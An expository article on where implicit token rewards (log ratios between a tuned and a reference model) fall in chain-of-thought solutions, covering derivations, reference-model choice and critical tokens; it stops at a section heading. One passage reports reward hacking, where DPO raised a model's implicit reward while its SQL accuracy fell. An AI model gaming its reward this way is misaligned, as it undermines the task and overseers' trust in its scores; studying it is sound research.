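# Where implicit token rewards fall within chain-of-thought solutions

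## What an implicit token reward is and where theory puts it

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short unit such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one of them. On a mathematics problem, a model usually writes intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer.

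Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's token probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict expert solutions token by token, producing a demonstration-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the solutions that pass.

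Researchers can read the change in probabilities as a score. They take the tuned model and a second model, the reference model, which is often the same model before the training. They run both over one finished solution and subtract, at each position, the log probability of the token under the reference model from its log probability under the tuned model. The difference is the implicit token reward, or log ratio:

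token reward = β · log( π(token given the text so far) / π_ref(token given the text so far) )

Here π is the tuned model, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. All logarithms are natural. With β = 1, a token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 has a reward of log 2, or +0.693. If its probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 instead, the reward is −0.693.

The reward is called "implicit" in contrast to that of an explicit reward model, which has an extra output layer that produces a score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss. They then differ only in whether the score comes from the added layer or from the token probabilities.

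Implicit rewards are appealing largely because they require less labelling and computation. A model that grades each step of a solution ordinarily needs a label for each step. A common way to produce these labels automatically is to sample several completions from every step and count how many reach the right answer. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) report that this takes 80 completions per problem for ten-step solutions with eight completions per step, and 38.8 times the computation of their own approach, which needs only a right-or-wrong label for the whole solution. The log ratio then gives a value for every token without further labelling.

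A separate question is whether those rewards fall in useful places, that is, which kinds of token hold most of the reward mass. A token's reward mass is its share of the summed absolute rewards in the solution. A wrong solution contains an error token, the token at which a human annotator sees the first mistake. It may also contain a critical token, after which sampled completions almost never reach the right answer. The critical token can come well before the error token, for instance where the solution adopts a method that seldom works. The rest of the text contains many surface markers, tokens that reflect the form of a step and don't change its content. These are formatting, hedges, connectives, stock openings and answer phrases.

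When training has brought a model to the exact optimum for a reward on correct answers, the implicit reward provably lies where the chance of success changes, so critical tokens are the natural candidates. Real models fall short of that optimum, and models tuned on demonstrations never received a reward for correctness.

### From a reward to a log ratio

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats writing a response as a sequence of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus every token written so far. The action a is the next token, and appending it to s gives the next state s′. Any token can receive a reward r(s, a). When a program or a judge scores only the finished solution, the reward is zero for every token except the last.

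Training of this kind maximizes the total reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over tokens drawn from the tuned model. The KL divergence is zero where the tuned model and the reference model agree and positive everywhere else, so a large β keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, where it started.

The optimum follows by working backwards from the end of the text. Write V(s′) for the best score, reward minus penalty, that a policy can still collect from the next state onwards. At state s the tuned model should then choose its probabilities to maximise

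Σ π(a given s) · [ r(s, a) + V(s′) − β · log( π(a given s) / π_ref(a given s) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Without the last term, the best choice would put all the probability on one token. With it, the best choice is a reweighted copy of the reference model:

π(a given s) = π_ref(a given s) · exp( (r(s, a) + V(s′)) / β ) / exp( V(s) / β )

The denominator has one job, which is to make the probabilities sum to one. That requirement fixes the soft value V(s):

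V(s) = β · log Σ π_ref(a given s) · exp( (r(s, a) + V(s′)) / β )

with V equal to zero once the text has ended. Rafailov and colleagues reach the same place by a slightly different route: they fold the reference term into a quantity Q, the total future reward that follows a given token, and use the soft Bellman equation, which ties the value of one state to the value of the next. Taking logarithms of the policy equation and moving π_ref to the left gives the identity on which the rest depends:

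β · log( π(a given s) / π_ref(a given s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's implicit reward equals its immediate reward plus the change in soft value that the token causes. Inside a chain of thought, the immediate reward is usually zero, which makes the implicit reward equal to the change in soft value.

Unrolling the recursion for soft value to the end of the text gives V(s) = β · log E[exp(R/β)], where R is the reward still to come and E averages over completions that the reference model would write from s. Soft value is therefore a kind of average outcome with extra weight on the good completions. Yuan and colleagues prove that a quantity of this form always lies between the ordinary average of the outcomes and the single best outcome, approaching the average as β grows and the best outcome as β shrinks.

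### Why the location of a reward is partly a convention

Summing the identity over a whole solution cancels the intermediate V terms, since each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves R − V(s₀), the total reward minus the soft value of the bare prompt. *LaSeR* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning in which a model scores its own answers, gives the same relation with the prompt term written as β · log Z(x). DPO uses this cancellation. Its loss is −log σ(difference), where σ is the logistic function and the difference is the summed token reward of the better response minus that of the worse. The unknown prompt term drops out because both responses start from the same prompt.

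So under an optimal model, the implicit token rewards of all wrong solutions to one problem add up to the same total, and can differ only in how that total is spread over the tokens.

In reinforcement learning, this spreading is called potential-based shaping. It adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each token, where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Rafailov and colleagues rely on a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, and they show that it also leaves all preferences between responses to one prompt unchanged. *Length Value Model* (2026), a paper on predicting response length token by token, gives the conditions for the guarantee: the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the task (a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less), and the potential must stay fixed while the policy trains. If the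 potential changes with the policy, the guarantee no longer applies directly.

In the identity above, soft value is the potential. A reward of 1 on the last token of every correct solution therefore defines the same goal as the log ratio spread over all its tokens, so no record of the model's choices could distinguish them. Infinitely many other rewards also define this goal, including some that add reward at an arbitrary token and subtract it at the next. The log ratio is the version that gives each token credit or blame at the point where the prospects of success change. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called an advantage.

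Such a scheme penalizes a token by how much it lowers the solution's chance of success, whether or not the token is a visible mistake. A mistake earns only a small penalty if the solution already had almost no chance. If a harmless-looking choice of method removed most of the chance, the penalty falls on that token, even though an annotator would not flag it. Experiments measure these drops by resampling completions from successive positions.

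### A plan and a slip

For example, suppose β = 1 and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reference model first chooses plan A or plan B with probability 0.5 each. Plan A then leads to a right answer 90% of the time and plan B 10% of the time. A single later token, the slip, determines whether a solution fails.

The soft value after plan A is log(0.9·e + 0.1) = 0.935. After plan B it is log(0.1·e + 0.9) = 0.159. Before the choice it is log(1.859) = 0.620, where 1.859 is the average of the two expressions in parentheses. The rewards are differences between these values, with the outcome added at the end.

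| Token | Soft value before | Outcome or soft value after | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.620 | 0.935 | +0.315 |
| Plan B | 0.620 | 0.159 | −0.462 |
| Slip after plan A | 0.935 | 0 | −0.935 |
| Slip after plan B | 0.159 | 0 | −0.159 |
| Correct finish after plan A | 0.935 | 1 | +0.065 |
| Correct finish after plan B | 0.159 | 1 | +0.841 |

The token rewards in both failed solutions sum to −0.620, as they must (the entries for plan B add to −0.621 because of rounding), but they are distributed differently. In the solution that chose plan A and then slipped, the slip holds about 75% of the reward mass, and the plan token has a positive reward. In the solution that chose plan B, the plan token holds about 74% and the slip 26%. If an annotator marked the slip as the first mistake in both solutions, the log ratio would match the annotation only in the plan A solution, although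 it is exact in both.

The correct solutions show the same pattern. The right finish earns almost no reward after plan A, where it was expected, but earns +0.841 after plan B, where it was unexpected.

Suppose a solution opens a step with "So" instead of "Therefore", and the choice doesn't affect the chance of success. The soft value is the same before and after the token, and the token receives no reward of its own, so its log ratio is zero. This means an optimal model gives "So" the same probability as the reference model does. In the ideal case, surface markers like this one receive no implicit reward.

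The split in this example also depends on β, the strength of the penalty during training. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the plan B token gets a reward of −0.080 and the slip after it gets −0.885, so the plan's share of the mass drops from 74% to 8%. At this β, soft value is close to the value of the best possible outcome, and since plan B can still succeed, choosing it lowers that value only slightly. With a very large β, the rewards approach −0.4 and −0.1, and the plan's share approaches 80%. Multiplying the log ratios by a different constant after training scales every reward equally and leaves the shares unchanged.

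A small β also makes RLVR models with a weak penalty easier to interpret. With rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal model approaches the reference model restricted to its successful solutions as β shrinks. The log ratio, without the factor β, then approaches the log of the success rate after the token divided by the success rate before it. For plan B, this is log(0.1/0.5), or −1.609. For the slip, the log ratio falls without limit because the success rate drops to zero.

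### Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

The derivation began with a reward and an optimal policy, but SFT has only expert solutions and a loss that raises their probability. Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour, connects SFT to the derivation. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT is a special case of one method for this problem, inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021.

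Inverse reinforcement learning in this form looks for a reward under which the expert does better than the learner, while the learner makes its choices as random as it can afford. IQ-Learn avoids the double search over rewards and policies. It searches over Q alone, because Q fixes both the policy, through log π(a given s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and the reward, through r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′). The quantity to maximise is the average over expert solutions of

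Σ [ Q(s, a) − V(s′) ] − V(s₀)

where the sum runs over the tokens of one solution. Li and colleagues add and subtract V(s) inside the bracket. The sum splits into Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)], which is the log probability of the solution, and a chain of value differences that collapses to V(s₀) minus the value at the end. The value at the end is zero and V(s₀) cancels against the last term. What remains is the log probability of the expert's tokens, which is exactly what SFT maximises.

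The proof requires that appending a token lead to exactly one next state and that the text have a finite length. Both hold for language models. There must also be no discount, because a discount would weight early tokens more than late ones, and the result would no longer be ordinary SFT. Finally, the method's penalty on rewards must have a linear conjugate, which means that the implied rewards enter the objective as a plain sum, with no extra penalty on their size.

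Under these conditions the log probability of each token under the demonstration-tuned model equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), for some reward r that explains the demonstrations. Li and colleagues conclude that SFT learns a reward for every token and does more than imitate.

Rafailov and colleagues observe that any language model is optimal for some reward function on tokens, so the theorem guarantees that a reward exists but doesn't specify what it favours. If the expert reasons correctly and always puts the final answer in a box, the implied reward favours both boxes and whatever correct reasoning looks like in those demonstrations. The data contain no label that separates the two, and even a perfect fit recovers the reward only up to shaping.

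Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most a constant times the gap between the tuned model's behaviour and the expert's, which is a reason to trust that reward. The bound assumes a strongly convex penalty on rewards, meaning that the penalty curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate. The equivalence with SFT assumes no such penalty, so without a further argument the bound does not carry over to an ordinary demonstration-tuned model.

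Yuan and colleagues prove that, for any two language models, the log ratios, scaled by β and summed up to a given token, equal β · log E[exp(r/β)], the soft average of the final score r over completions by the reference model. The proof requires only that probabilities sum to one. But r is itself the sum of the scaled log ratios over the finished solution, so the running total predicts a score computed from the two models' probabilities. That score reflects correctness only if training made it do so.

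In their experiments, they trained the models on 33,000 problems with eight sampled solutions each, labelled right or wrong. They then used the resulting scores to choose among candidate solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Averaged over three solution-writing models and several numbers of candidates, the DPO version chose a correct answer 50.4% of the time, against 47.8% for their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that trains on automatic step labels. Each candidate's score was that of its lowest-scoring step, so the test evaluates the choice between solutions and, at most, the scoring of steps, but not where the reward falls within a step.

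### A ceiling on rewards, and mass wherever models differ

A probability cannot exceed 1, so log π cannot exceed 0, and a token's log ratio cannot exceed −log π_ref. This upper bound is 0.105 for a token to which the reference model gives probability 0.9, 0.693 at probability 0.5, and 4.605 at probability 0.01. The log ratio has no lower bound. If the tuned model cut a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.009, the log ratio would be −4.605.

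Because of this ceiling, routine correct steps in written mathematics can receive almost no positive reward. After "40 × 10 =", for example, a competent reference model already gives the correct digits a probability near 1, so training can barely raise it. The log ratio can be large and positive only at tokens that the reference model found unlikely, which might be part of an inspired choice of method or an unusual turn of phrase. Yuan and colleagues note that a good step that is likely under both models therefore receives little reward, while a bad step that is unlikely under both can receive more than it should.

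A ratio also measures only relative change, so a high reward does not mean that the tuned model would write the token. Razin and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to tell valid from invalid Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start). Its log ratios ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model produced no valid routes when asked to generate one.

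The other limit concerns averages. When the next token is drawn from the tuned model, the average log ratio over the possible tokens is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two models at that position. Rewards on the tuned model's own text are therefore positive on average wherever the models differ, whatever the reason. Rafailov and colleagues show that when tokens are drawn from the reference model instead, the average log ratio is minus the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so it is negative wherever the models differ. The same pair of models can therefore give mostly positive or mostly negative rewards, depending on which model generated the solution.

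In the plan example, the optimal model raises the probability of plan A from 0.5 to 0.685, and the KL divergence at that position is only 0.070. A stock opening can change much more. If the expert demonstrations nearly always begin a step with "Therefore", SFT might raise that token's probability from 0.2 in the reference model to 0.95. Its implicit reward would then be +1.558, higher than that of any token in the plan example, and the KL divergence at its position would be about 1.34, some nineteen times that at the plan position. The identity would still hold, because the reward implied by the demonstrations includes a reward for "Therefore", but the assumption that the reward concerns only the answer would be false.

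Training can also make reward depend on wording even when the labels concern meaning, as Razin and colleagues show for the log ratios of whole responses. They analyze how one training step on a preferred response changes the score of another response. For an explicit reward model, the change depends on whether the two responses have similar internal representations, which tend to encode meaning. For an implicit reward model, it also depends on whether the responses share tokens. When two tokens are interchangeable in context, raising the probability of one takes probability from the other, so a paraphrase of a good response can lose reward.

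In a controlled experiment, both kinds of reward model were trained to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance, which means they usually ranked a paraphrased disagreement above a paraphrased agreement. The models in this experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the mathematical analysis assumes that internal representations stay fixed during training, though in the experiments they do not. Larger models, of up to 8 billion parameters, showed a milder form of the same weakness under paraphrase and translation. When the subject matter changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. Implicit models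 thus tend to rely on wording, and how much this hurts their accuracy depends on the task.

### How the reference model changes the measurement

Each log ratio compares the tuned model with a reference model, so using a different reference model can turn a large reward into a small one for the same token in the same solution.

The plan example shows by how much. Suppose we train one model to imitate only the base model's correct solutions and another to imitate only its wrong ones. Nine in ten correct solutions use plan A, so the first model chooses plan A with probability 0.9. The second chooses it with probability 0.1. Suppose also that a checkpoint saved halfway through the training on correct solutions chooses plan A with probability 0.7. Finally, suppose the base model writes the stock opening with probability 0.2, the halfway checkpoint with 0.8, and both fully trained models with 0.95,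 since right and wrong solutions share a format. With β = 1, the model trained on correct solutions gives the following rewards.

| Reference model | Plan A | Plan B | Stock opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.588 | −1.609 | +1.558 |
| Half-trained checkpoint | +0.251 | −1.099 | +0.172 |
| Model trained on wrong solutions | +2.197 | −2.197 | 0 |

When the base model is the reference, the log ratio reflects everything that fine-tuning changed. The stock opening has a larger log ratio than the choice of the better plan, even though the opening has nothing to do with success.

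Using a half-trained checkpoint as the reference removes what the model had already learned by that point. If the model learns format early, as the table assumes, the comparison loses most of the style and keeps the progress made in the second half of training. Li and colleagues use this reference and describe the result as a measure of "incremental competence". In their theory, the subtraction leaves the difference between two implied rewards, plus a shaping term. That difference is zero only if the models agree, because two models with different probabilities cannot both be optimal for the same reward under the same objective. A token that the checkpoint had already mastered receives almost no reward, however important it is to the solution.

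They tested the choice of reference by training models further on the recovered rewards and having GPT-4o compare the outputs with those of the original SFT model. Across four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a checkpoint from about halfway through the training data worked best. An early checkpoint inflated the rewards and made them noisier, while a late one was so close to the final model that the signal shrank. With no reference, the win rate of LLaMA-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, fell from 60.6% to 49.8%. They attribute the drop to a bias toward short answers, which arises because raw log probabilities are never positive and each additional token lowers the total. These results show how useful the rewards are for training on general instructions, but not whether a midpoint checkpoint places most of the reward on reasoning.

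When the reference model is trained on wrong solutions, the reward instead shows whether a token occurs more often in right solutions or in wrong ones. If both sets of solutions come from the same writer and both models fit them perfectly, the log ratio equals the change in the log odds of a correct answer. Style cancels where right and wrong solutions share it, but differences in style still affect the reward. If wrong solutions run longer or hedge more, for example, hedges will get negative rewards even when they are only a symptom of a hard problem. The higher values in the table arise because the ceiling for plan A rises from 0.693 to 2.303 when the reference model gives that plan a probability of 0.1.

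In DPO, the reference model has usually already gone through SFT on the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that this choice makes the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses decline during training, while the gap between them widens. Preferred responses resemble text from the reference model, and on such text the average log ratio has to be negative once the trained model differs from the reference. When they skipped the SFT stage, the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. A negative reward on a token is therefore weak evidence of an error until one compares it with the rewards of nearby tokens.

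Yuan and colleagues also tried scoring solutions without the reference model. When choosing among 64 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their DPO-trained model was right on 57.0% of problems with the reference and 57.6% without it. When the candidates came from a weaker Mistral model, it was right on 28.8% with the reference and 27.8% without it. Even the untuned reference model's own log probabilities averaged 45.8% across all the settings, against 50.4% for the full method. Subtracting the reference model's log probabilities therefore made little difference to choosing between finished solutions, but it matters a great deal for scoring individual tokens, because without it every low-probability token scores badly, including a correct but unusual number or the first word of a new idea.

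## One altered number: rewards shown token by token

Subtracting the reference model's log probabilities is meant to separate wrong tokens from merely unusual ones. The early evidence that it does so consists mostly of coloured figures. Researchers change a word or number in a correct response by hand, compute the implicit reward of every token in both versions, and print the versions side by side with each token shaded by its reward. If the changed token stands out while the others look much as before, they conclude that the model performs credit assignment, which means tracing the quality of a whole response to the tokens responsible for it.

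### A job offer in a Reddit summary

Rafailov and colleagues published such a figure in 2024, in the paper that derived the token reward. They used Pythia 2.8B, a small model even then. They first fine-tuned it on summaries, then trained it with DPO at β = 0.1 on about 65,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries, using human judgements of which summary in each pair was better. The fine-tuned model was the reference.

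The post in the figure is by someone who named a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 in a job interview and received an offer of $38,000. The correct summary mentions an offer of "38k" for an "entry level position". The altered summary changes these to "250k" and a "management position". Rafailov and colleagues report that the model identifies both errors and gives the remaining tokens comparable rewards in the two versions. An appendix adds two more examples. One incorrect summary describes a runner with shin splints as having a "busted knee", and the other mentions an "iPhone" when the question is about Sony and Canon cameras. In all three cases, the summed reward is also higher for the correct summary.

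Part of the stability that Rafailov and colleagues describe is guaranteed, because a token's probability depends only on the text before it. The two summaries of the job offer share their first ten words, so those words get identical rewards whatever the model has learned. Only the tokens after "250k" can show whether the error disturbs later rewards. Rafailov and colleagues note that the model still gives these tokens reasonable rewards and also picks out the "management position". They suggest that it may be combining what it learned from different training examples.

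The figure shows the rewards as shades, and the discussion gives no values for them. Rafailov and colleagues call the observations qualitative and ask for a larger study. The summaries also contain no chain of thought. An error in a summary contradicts the post, which is in the model's input, so a model that is good at copying can assign "250k" a low probability without reasoning about salaries.

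### The overtime problem

In October 2025, Li and colleagues repeated the demonstration on a mathematics solution. They tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a collection of prompts with answers written by other language models, and used the half-trained checkpoint as the reference.

In the problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. The question is how much she earns in a 45-hour week. The correct solution adds 40 × 10 = 400 for the regular hours and 5 × 1.2 × 10 = 60 for the overtime to get 460. The altered solution has 5 × 2.2 × 10 = 110 for the overtime, as if she earned the regular rate plus another 1.2 times that rate, and ends with 510.

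The integer part of "2.2" receives a low reward, and Li and colleagues take this to show that the reward can identify a wrong step. But "1.2 times" appears in both the question and the preceding sentence of the solution, so a model could assign the "2" a low probability just by predicting the same number again, much as the summarising model only had to predict "38k".

Li and colleagues also point to a "5" with a relatively high reward. The question never mentions five hours of overtime, so the solution has skipped the subtraction 45 − 40, and they read the high reward as recognition of a valid step. But the log ratio compares the "5" with every other way of continuing the text, including equally correct ones. They locate the "5" only by its row in the figure, so they could mean the one in the altered solution's phrase "the remaining 5 hours" or the factor in the multiplication. In the first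 case, the main competitor is "hours", as in the correct solution's "the remaining hours", and a high reward could mean that the tuned model has become more inclined to state the number there. In the second case, one competitor is the bracket that opens "(45 − 40)". In either case, the high reward could come from a change in how explicitly the model writes rather than from a better grasp of the problem.

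Finally, the wrong answer, 510, has a lower reward than the right answer has in the correct solution. Li and colleagues explain that the later calculations are correct in themselves but lead to a wrong result. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reward follows the chance of success. The altered solution already contains the wrong overtime pay by the time it reaches its answer, so the chance of success is close to zero before and after the answer, unless the model still has a real prospect of going back to correct the error. In the correct solution, the chance is close to one before and after the answer. A model optimal for correct answers would thus assign little reward to either answer. A clear gap between them suggests, more simply, that the tuned model can work out 460 from the question and is more confident of it than the half-trained checkpoint was.

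### Wrong tokens with high rewards

A person wrote the error in these examples, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, show what can happen when the tuned model writes it. They studied text-to-SQL, which means turning an ordinary question into a query in the database language SQL. They trained models with SFT and then DPO, either on bare queries or on queries with a chain of thought that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

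Liu and colleagues' coloured example is a query that the database cannot run, written by a model trained on bare queries. One of its wrong tokens has an exceptionally high reward, although that token appears nowhere in the training data. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward without getting better at the task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO on bare queries raised the share of queries that would not run from 2.0% to 19.6%, and the average implicit reward of the model's own output kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. Some failed queries switch to Chinese halfway through, and another repeats "alignment" over and over, but the paper prints these without token rewards.

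When the model wrote a chain of thought, the share of queries that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1% during DPO, and the average reward levelled off when accuracy did. This suggests that the total reward is more trustworthy when the model writes out its reasoning. These results do not show where the reward falls within the reasoning, and neither does the coloured example, which contains no reasoning.

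By definition, the log ratio gives a high reward to a wrong token that DPO made more likely and the model then wrote. A hand-edited error is usually a token that neither model would have chosen, so examples built from such errors leave out the mistakes that training introduced. The implicit reward is most misleading for those mistakes.

Even so, Liu and colleagues repeat the claim about credit assignment in an appendix, citing Rafailov and colleagues as evidence that DPO can, to some extent, pass the reward for a whole response on to its key tokens. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO with token-level risk scores, builds a related interpretation into its method. It computes the log ratio of each token in a rejected response and treats a large value as a sign of overconfidence in low-quality text. That would fit the failed SQL query, but the log ratio does not measure quality,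 and the label "rejected" applies to the whole response. If someone rejected the altered overtime solution, the rejected response would still include the correct line 40 × 10 = 400, where a high log ratio would be no cause for concern.

Another published figure shows a weaker signal than those of Rafailov and Li. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) colours the tokens of a better and a worse response by their rewards under a model trained with DPO. The rewards are nearly uniform. A few wrong tokens in the worse response, such as "13", get lower rewards, but the model misses subtler differences between the responses. The work uses the figure to argue for its own variant of DPO, which gives more reward to key phrases such as "descending order", so a pair on which ordinary DPO does poorly would support its argument. The earlier papers would benefit instead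 from examples on which DPO does well, and a single example cannot show which result is typical.

### Plain log probability as a control

None of these figures compares the implicit reward with each token's plain log probability, without subtracting the reference model's. An edited number is improbable under almost any competent model, so log probability alone would probably have marked "250k" and "2.2" as well. If it did, the figures would show only that the model gives the altered numbers low probability, and would not be evidence that fine-tuning produced a reward that locates errors.

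The two measures can disagree, as the following invented probabilities show.

| Token | Probability under reference model | Probability under tuned model | Log ratio (β = 1) | Plain log probability under tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-edited digit | 0.01 | 0.004 | −0.916 | −5.521 |
| Plausible slip | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.693 | −1.609 |
| Correct but rare wording | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | −4.605 |
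| Correct wording that training made less common | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.099 | −2.303 |

Both measures give the edited digit a low score, so an example with an edited digit can't distinguish them. They differ on the plausible slip, which plain log probability ranks as the least suspicious of the four tokens and the log ratio scores well below the rare wording. The subtraction should be worth doing for this kind of error. The last row shows that the log ratio can fail, because it gives the lowest reward in the table to a correct phrase that the model has merely learned to avoid.

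When Li and colleagues dropped the reference model, they used the log probabilities only as a reward for further training, so we can't tell from that test which token in the overtime problem would have scored lowest.

Another drawback of edited numbers is that their rewards can be large even when both probabilities are tiny, because a log ratio measures only relative change. If the half-trained checkpoint gave the wrong digit a probability of 0.001 and the final model gave it 0.0002, the reward would be −1.609, although the probability fell by only 0.0008. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated token and lowers the total probability of the alternatives, but it doesn't directly specify how that total is divided among them. Part of a large negative reward on an edited digit may therefore be an accident of that division.

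### What a quantitative test would measure

The figures also don't show how many unaltered tokens had rewards as extreme as the error's, and shading makes this hard to judge. If an error token had a reward of −2 and the other 99 tokens in the solution had rewards with an average size of 0.05, the error would be by far the darkest spot but would hold only 29% of the reward mass.

A better test would need many solutions, chosen before anyone has seen the rewards, with the position of the first error known in each. It would have to include both errors that models made and errors inserted by hand. For every solution, researchers would rank the tokens by log ratio and record where the error token falls. In a solution of 100 tokens, a random guess finds the error 1% of the time, so even a modest hit rate could be informative. The researchers would then repeat the ranking with the plain log probabilities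 of the tuned model and of the reference model, and report how much the log ratio improves on each. Each token must be compared with others in the same solution, because someone looking for an unknown error has no correct version to check against. Showing that "2" scores lower than "1" did in the correct version is an easier test.

A test should also count false alarms, meaning the correct tokens that score at least as low as each error found. Some edits should change the text without making it wrong. In the overtime problem, for example, 5 × 1.2 × 10 = 60 could become 5 × 12 = 60, which is correct but breaks the repetition of "1.2". If the "12" lost as much reward as the "2.2", the log ratio would be responding to surprise. If it lost much less, that would be stronger evidence of credit assignment than any of the published figures.

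The result should also hold at more than one point in training. *Se-DPO* (2026), another proposal for weighting tokens in DPO, tracked the size of the implicit rewards through a training run. The overall ranking of tokens came to resemble the final one, but the fifth of tokens with the largest rewards had only limited overlap with the final top fifth. In a separate run, it tracked the weights that its own method learns for each token. The top fifth early in training shared 33.6% of its tokens with the final top fifth, compared with an expected 20% for two random selections. A figure drawn from one checkpoint may therefore highlight tokens that a figure from another checkpoint would not. In Li and colleagues' method the reference model is also a checkpoint, so a proper test would have to vary both models.

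## Critical tokens and visible errors in failed solutions

To test implicit rewards on models' own errors, researchers need to know where each solution went wrong. That point could be the error token, which an annotator would mark, or the critical token, where theory predicts the implicit reward will fall. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) located both in the same solutions and found that they usually differ.

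### How resampling finds a critical token

They used the open model Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set. From each set they took 100 solutions that ended in a wrong answer. At every token they cut the solution off, had the model complete it 64 times, and recorded how many of these rollouts reached the right answer. The critical token is the first one with no successes, provided that the success rate stays below 5% at every later token.

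The second condition is there because 64 failures do not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is 2%, all 64 rollouts fail 27% of the time. A zero at one token could therefore be bad luck, and four or more successes at a later token would reveal that.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, the critical token is the word "owed". Most completions that keep it reach a wrong answer, but when the researchers force the model to write "paid" instead, it reaches the right answer much more often. Neither word is a number or part of a calculation. The choice between them presumably determines whether the solution next works out what someone still has to pay or what they have already paid.

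### Where annotators see the mistake

Human annotators marked the first mistake, or error token, in the same solutions. In GSM8K, the critical token and the error token differed in 65 of the 100 solutions, with the critical token first in 33 and the error token first in 32. In MATH, they differed in 87 solutions, with the critical token first in 56 and the error token first in 31. Lin and colleagues listed this difference among their main findings when they presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

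A critical token that comes before the visible mistake fits the earlier example of a bad plan followed by a slip. This order is more common in MATH, perhaps because harder problems have more methods that look reasonable but don't work.

When the error token comes first, the model can still reach the right answer after its visible mistake. It may correct the mistake, or the mistake may not affect the result. A reward that tracks the chance of success would penalize such a mistake moderately at most.

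These counts limit what any test against human labels can show. If an implicit reward put its largest penalty on the critical token in every solution, it would hit the annotated error token in only 35% of the GSM8K solutions and 13% of the MATH solutions. It would look like a poor error detector even though it matched the theory exactly. However, the counts treat a critical token one position before the error as a disagreement, just like one fifty positions before it, so a test that compared steps instead of tokens would probably show better agreement.

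Lin and colleagues also break the disagreements down by type of error. For GSM8K, they report a rate of 72.7% for solutions with a missing step and 82.3% for solutions with a "semantic misunderstanding". These percentages are swapped, both in the table and in the discussion of it. By their own counts, the rate is 82.4% (14 of 17) for missing steps and 72.7% (16 of 22) for misunderstandings. The critical token and the error token therefore differ more often in solutions with a missing step than in solutions with a misunderstanding. That makes sense, since an omission leaves no wrong token for an annotator to mark.

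### What happens when the model takes another token

To check that critical tokens matter, Lin and colleagues replaced each one with a different token sampled from the model's distribution and let the model continue. About 30% of the answers were right with one attempt per solution, and about 90% of the solutions had at least one right answer in 64 attempts. Repeated sampling kept failing when the critical token stayed in place.

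Lin and colleagues chose these tokens for having no successes, so the failures with the token in place are not independent evidence. The success rate after replacing the token is more informative, and it evidently varied widely between solutions. If every solution had had a 30% chance of success after the replacement, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in 64 attempts, but one in ten never did. In those solutions, the chance was probably already close to zero before the model wrote the critical token, which removed what remained.

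A comparison with other tokens would help, because the chance of success in a failed solution has to fall to zero somewhere, so even a random token lowers it slightly on average. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) makes such a comparison, but it chooses tokens differently, using paraphrases to find candidates in the early steps of a solution. In each of ten runs, the researchers tested a random 40% of the candidates from 100 failed solutions to MATH problems, and did the same with randomly selected tokens. Replacing the candidates improved accuracy significantly more than replacing the random tokens. This supports the idea that failures are concentrated at particular tokens, although it doesn't test the tokens that Lin and colleagues identified.

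Arithmetic also limits which tokens can cause a failure. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after every possible next token, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the critical token has a probability of 60% and always leads to a wrong answer, while the alternatives lead to a right answer 30% of the time. The chance of success before the token is then 0.4 × 30%, or 12%, so the critical token lowers it by 12 percentage points.

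A token that the sampling model was almost certain to write cannot lower the chance of success by much, because the chance before the token already takes it into account. A fall from 90% to 30%, for example, requires a token with a probability of at most one in seven. Plain log probability therefore already rules out many positions for large falls, and an implicit reward has to improve on that. The coloured figures did not compare implicit rewards with plain log probability.

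### Critical commas and function words

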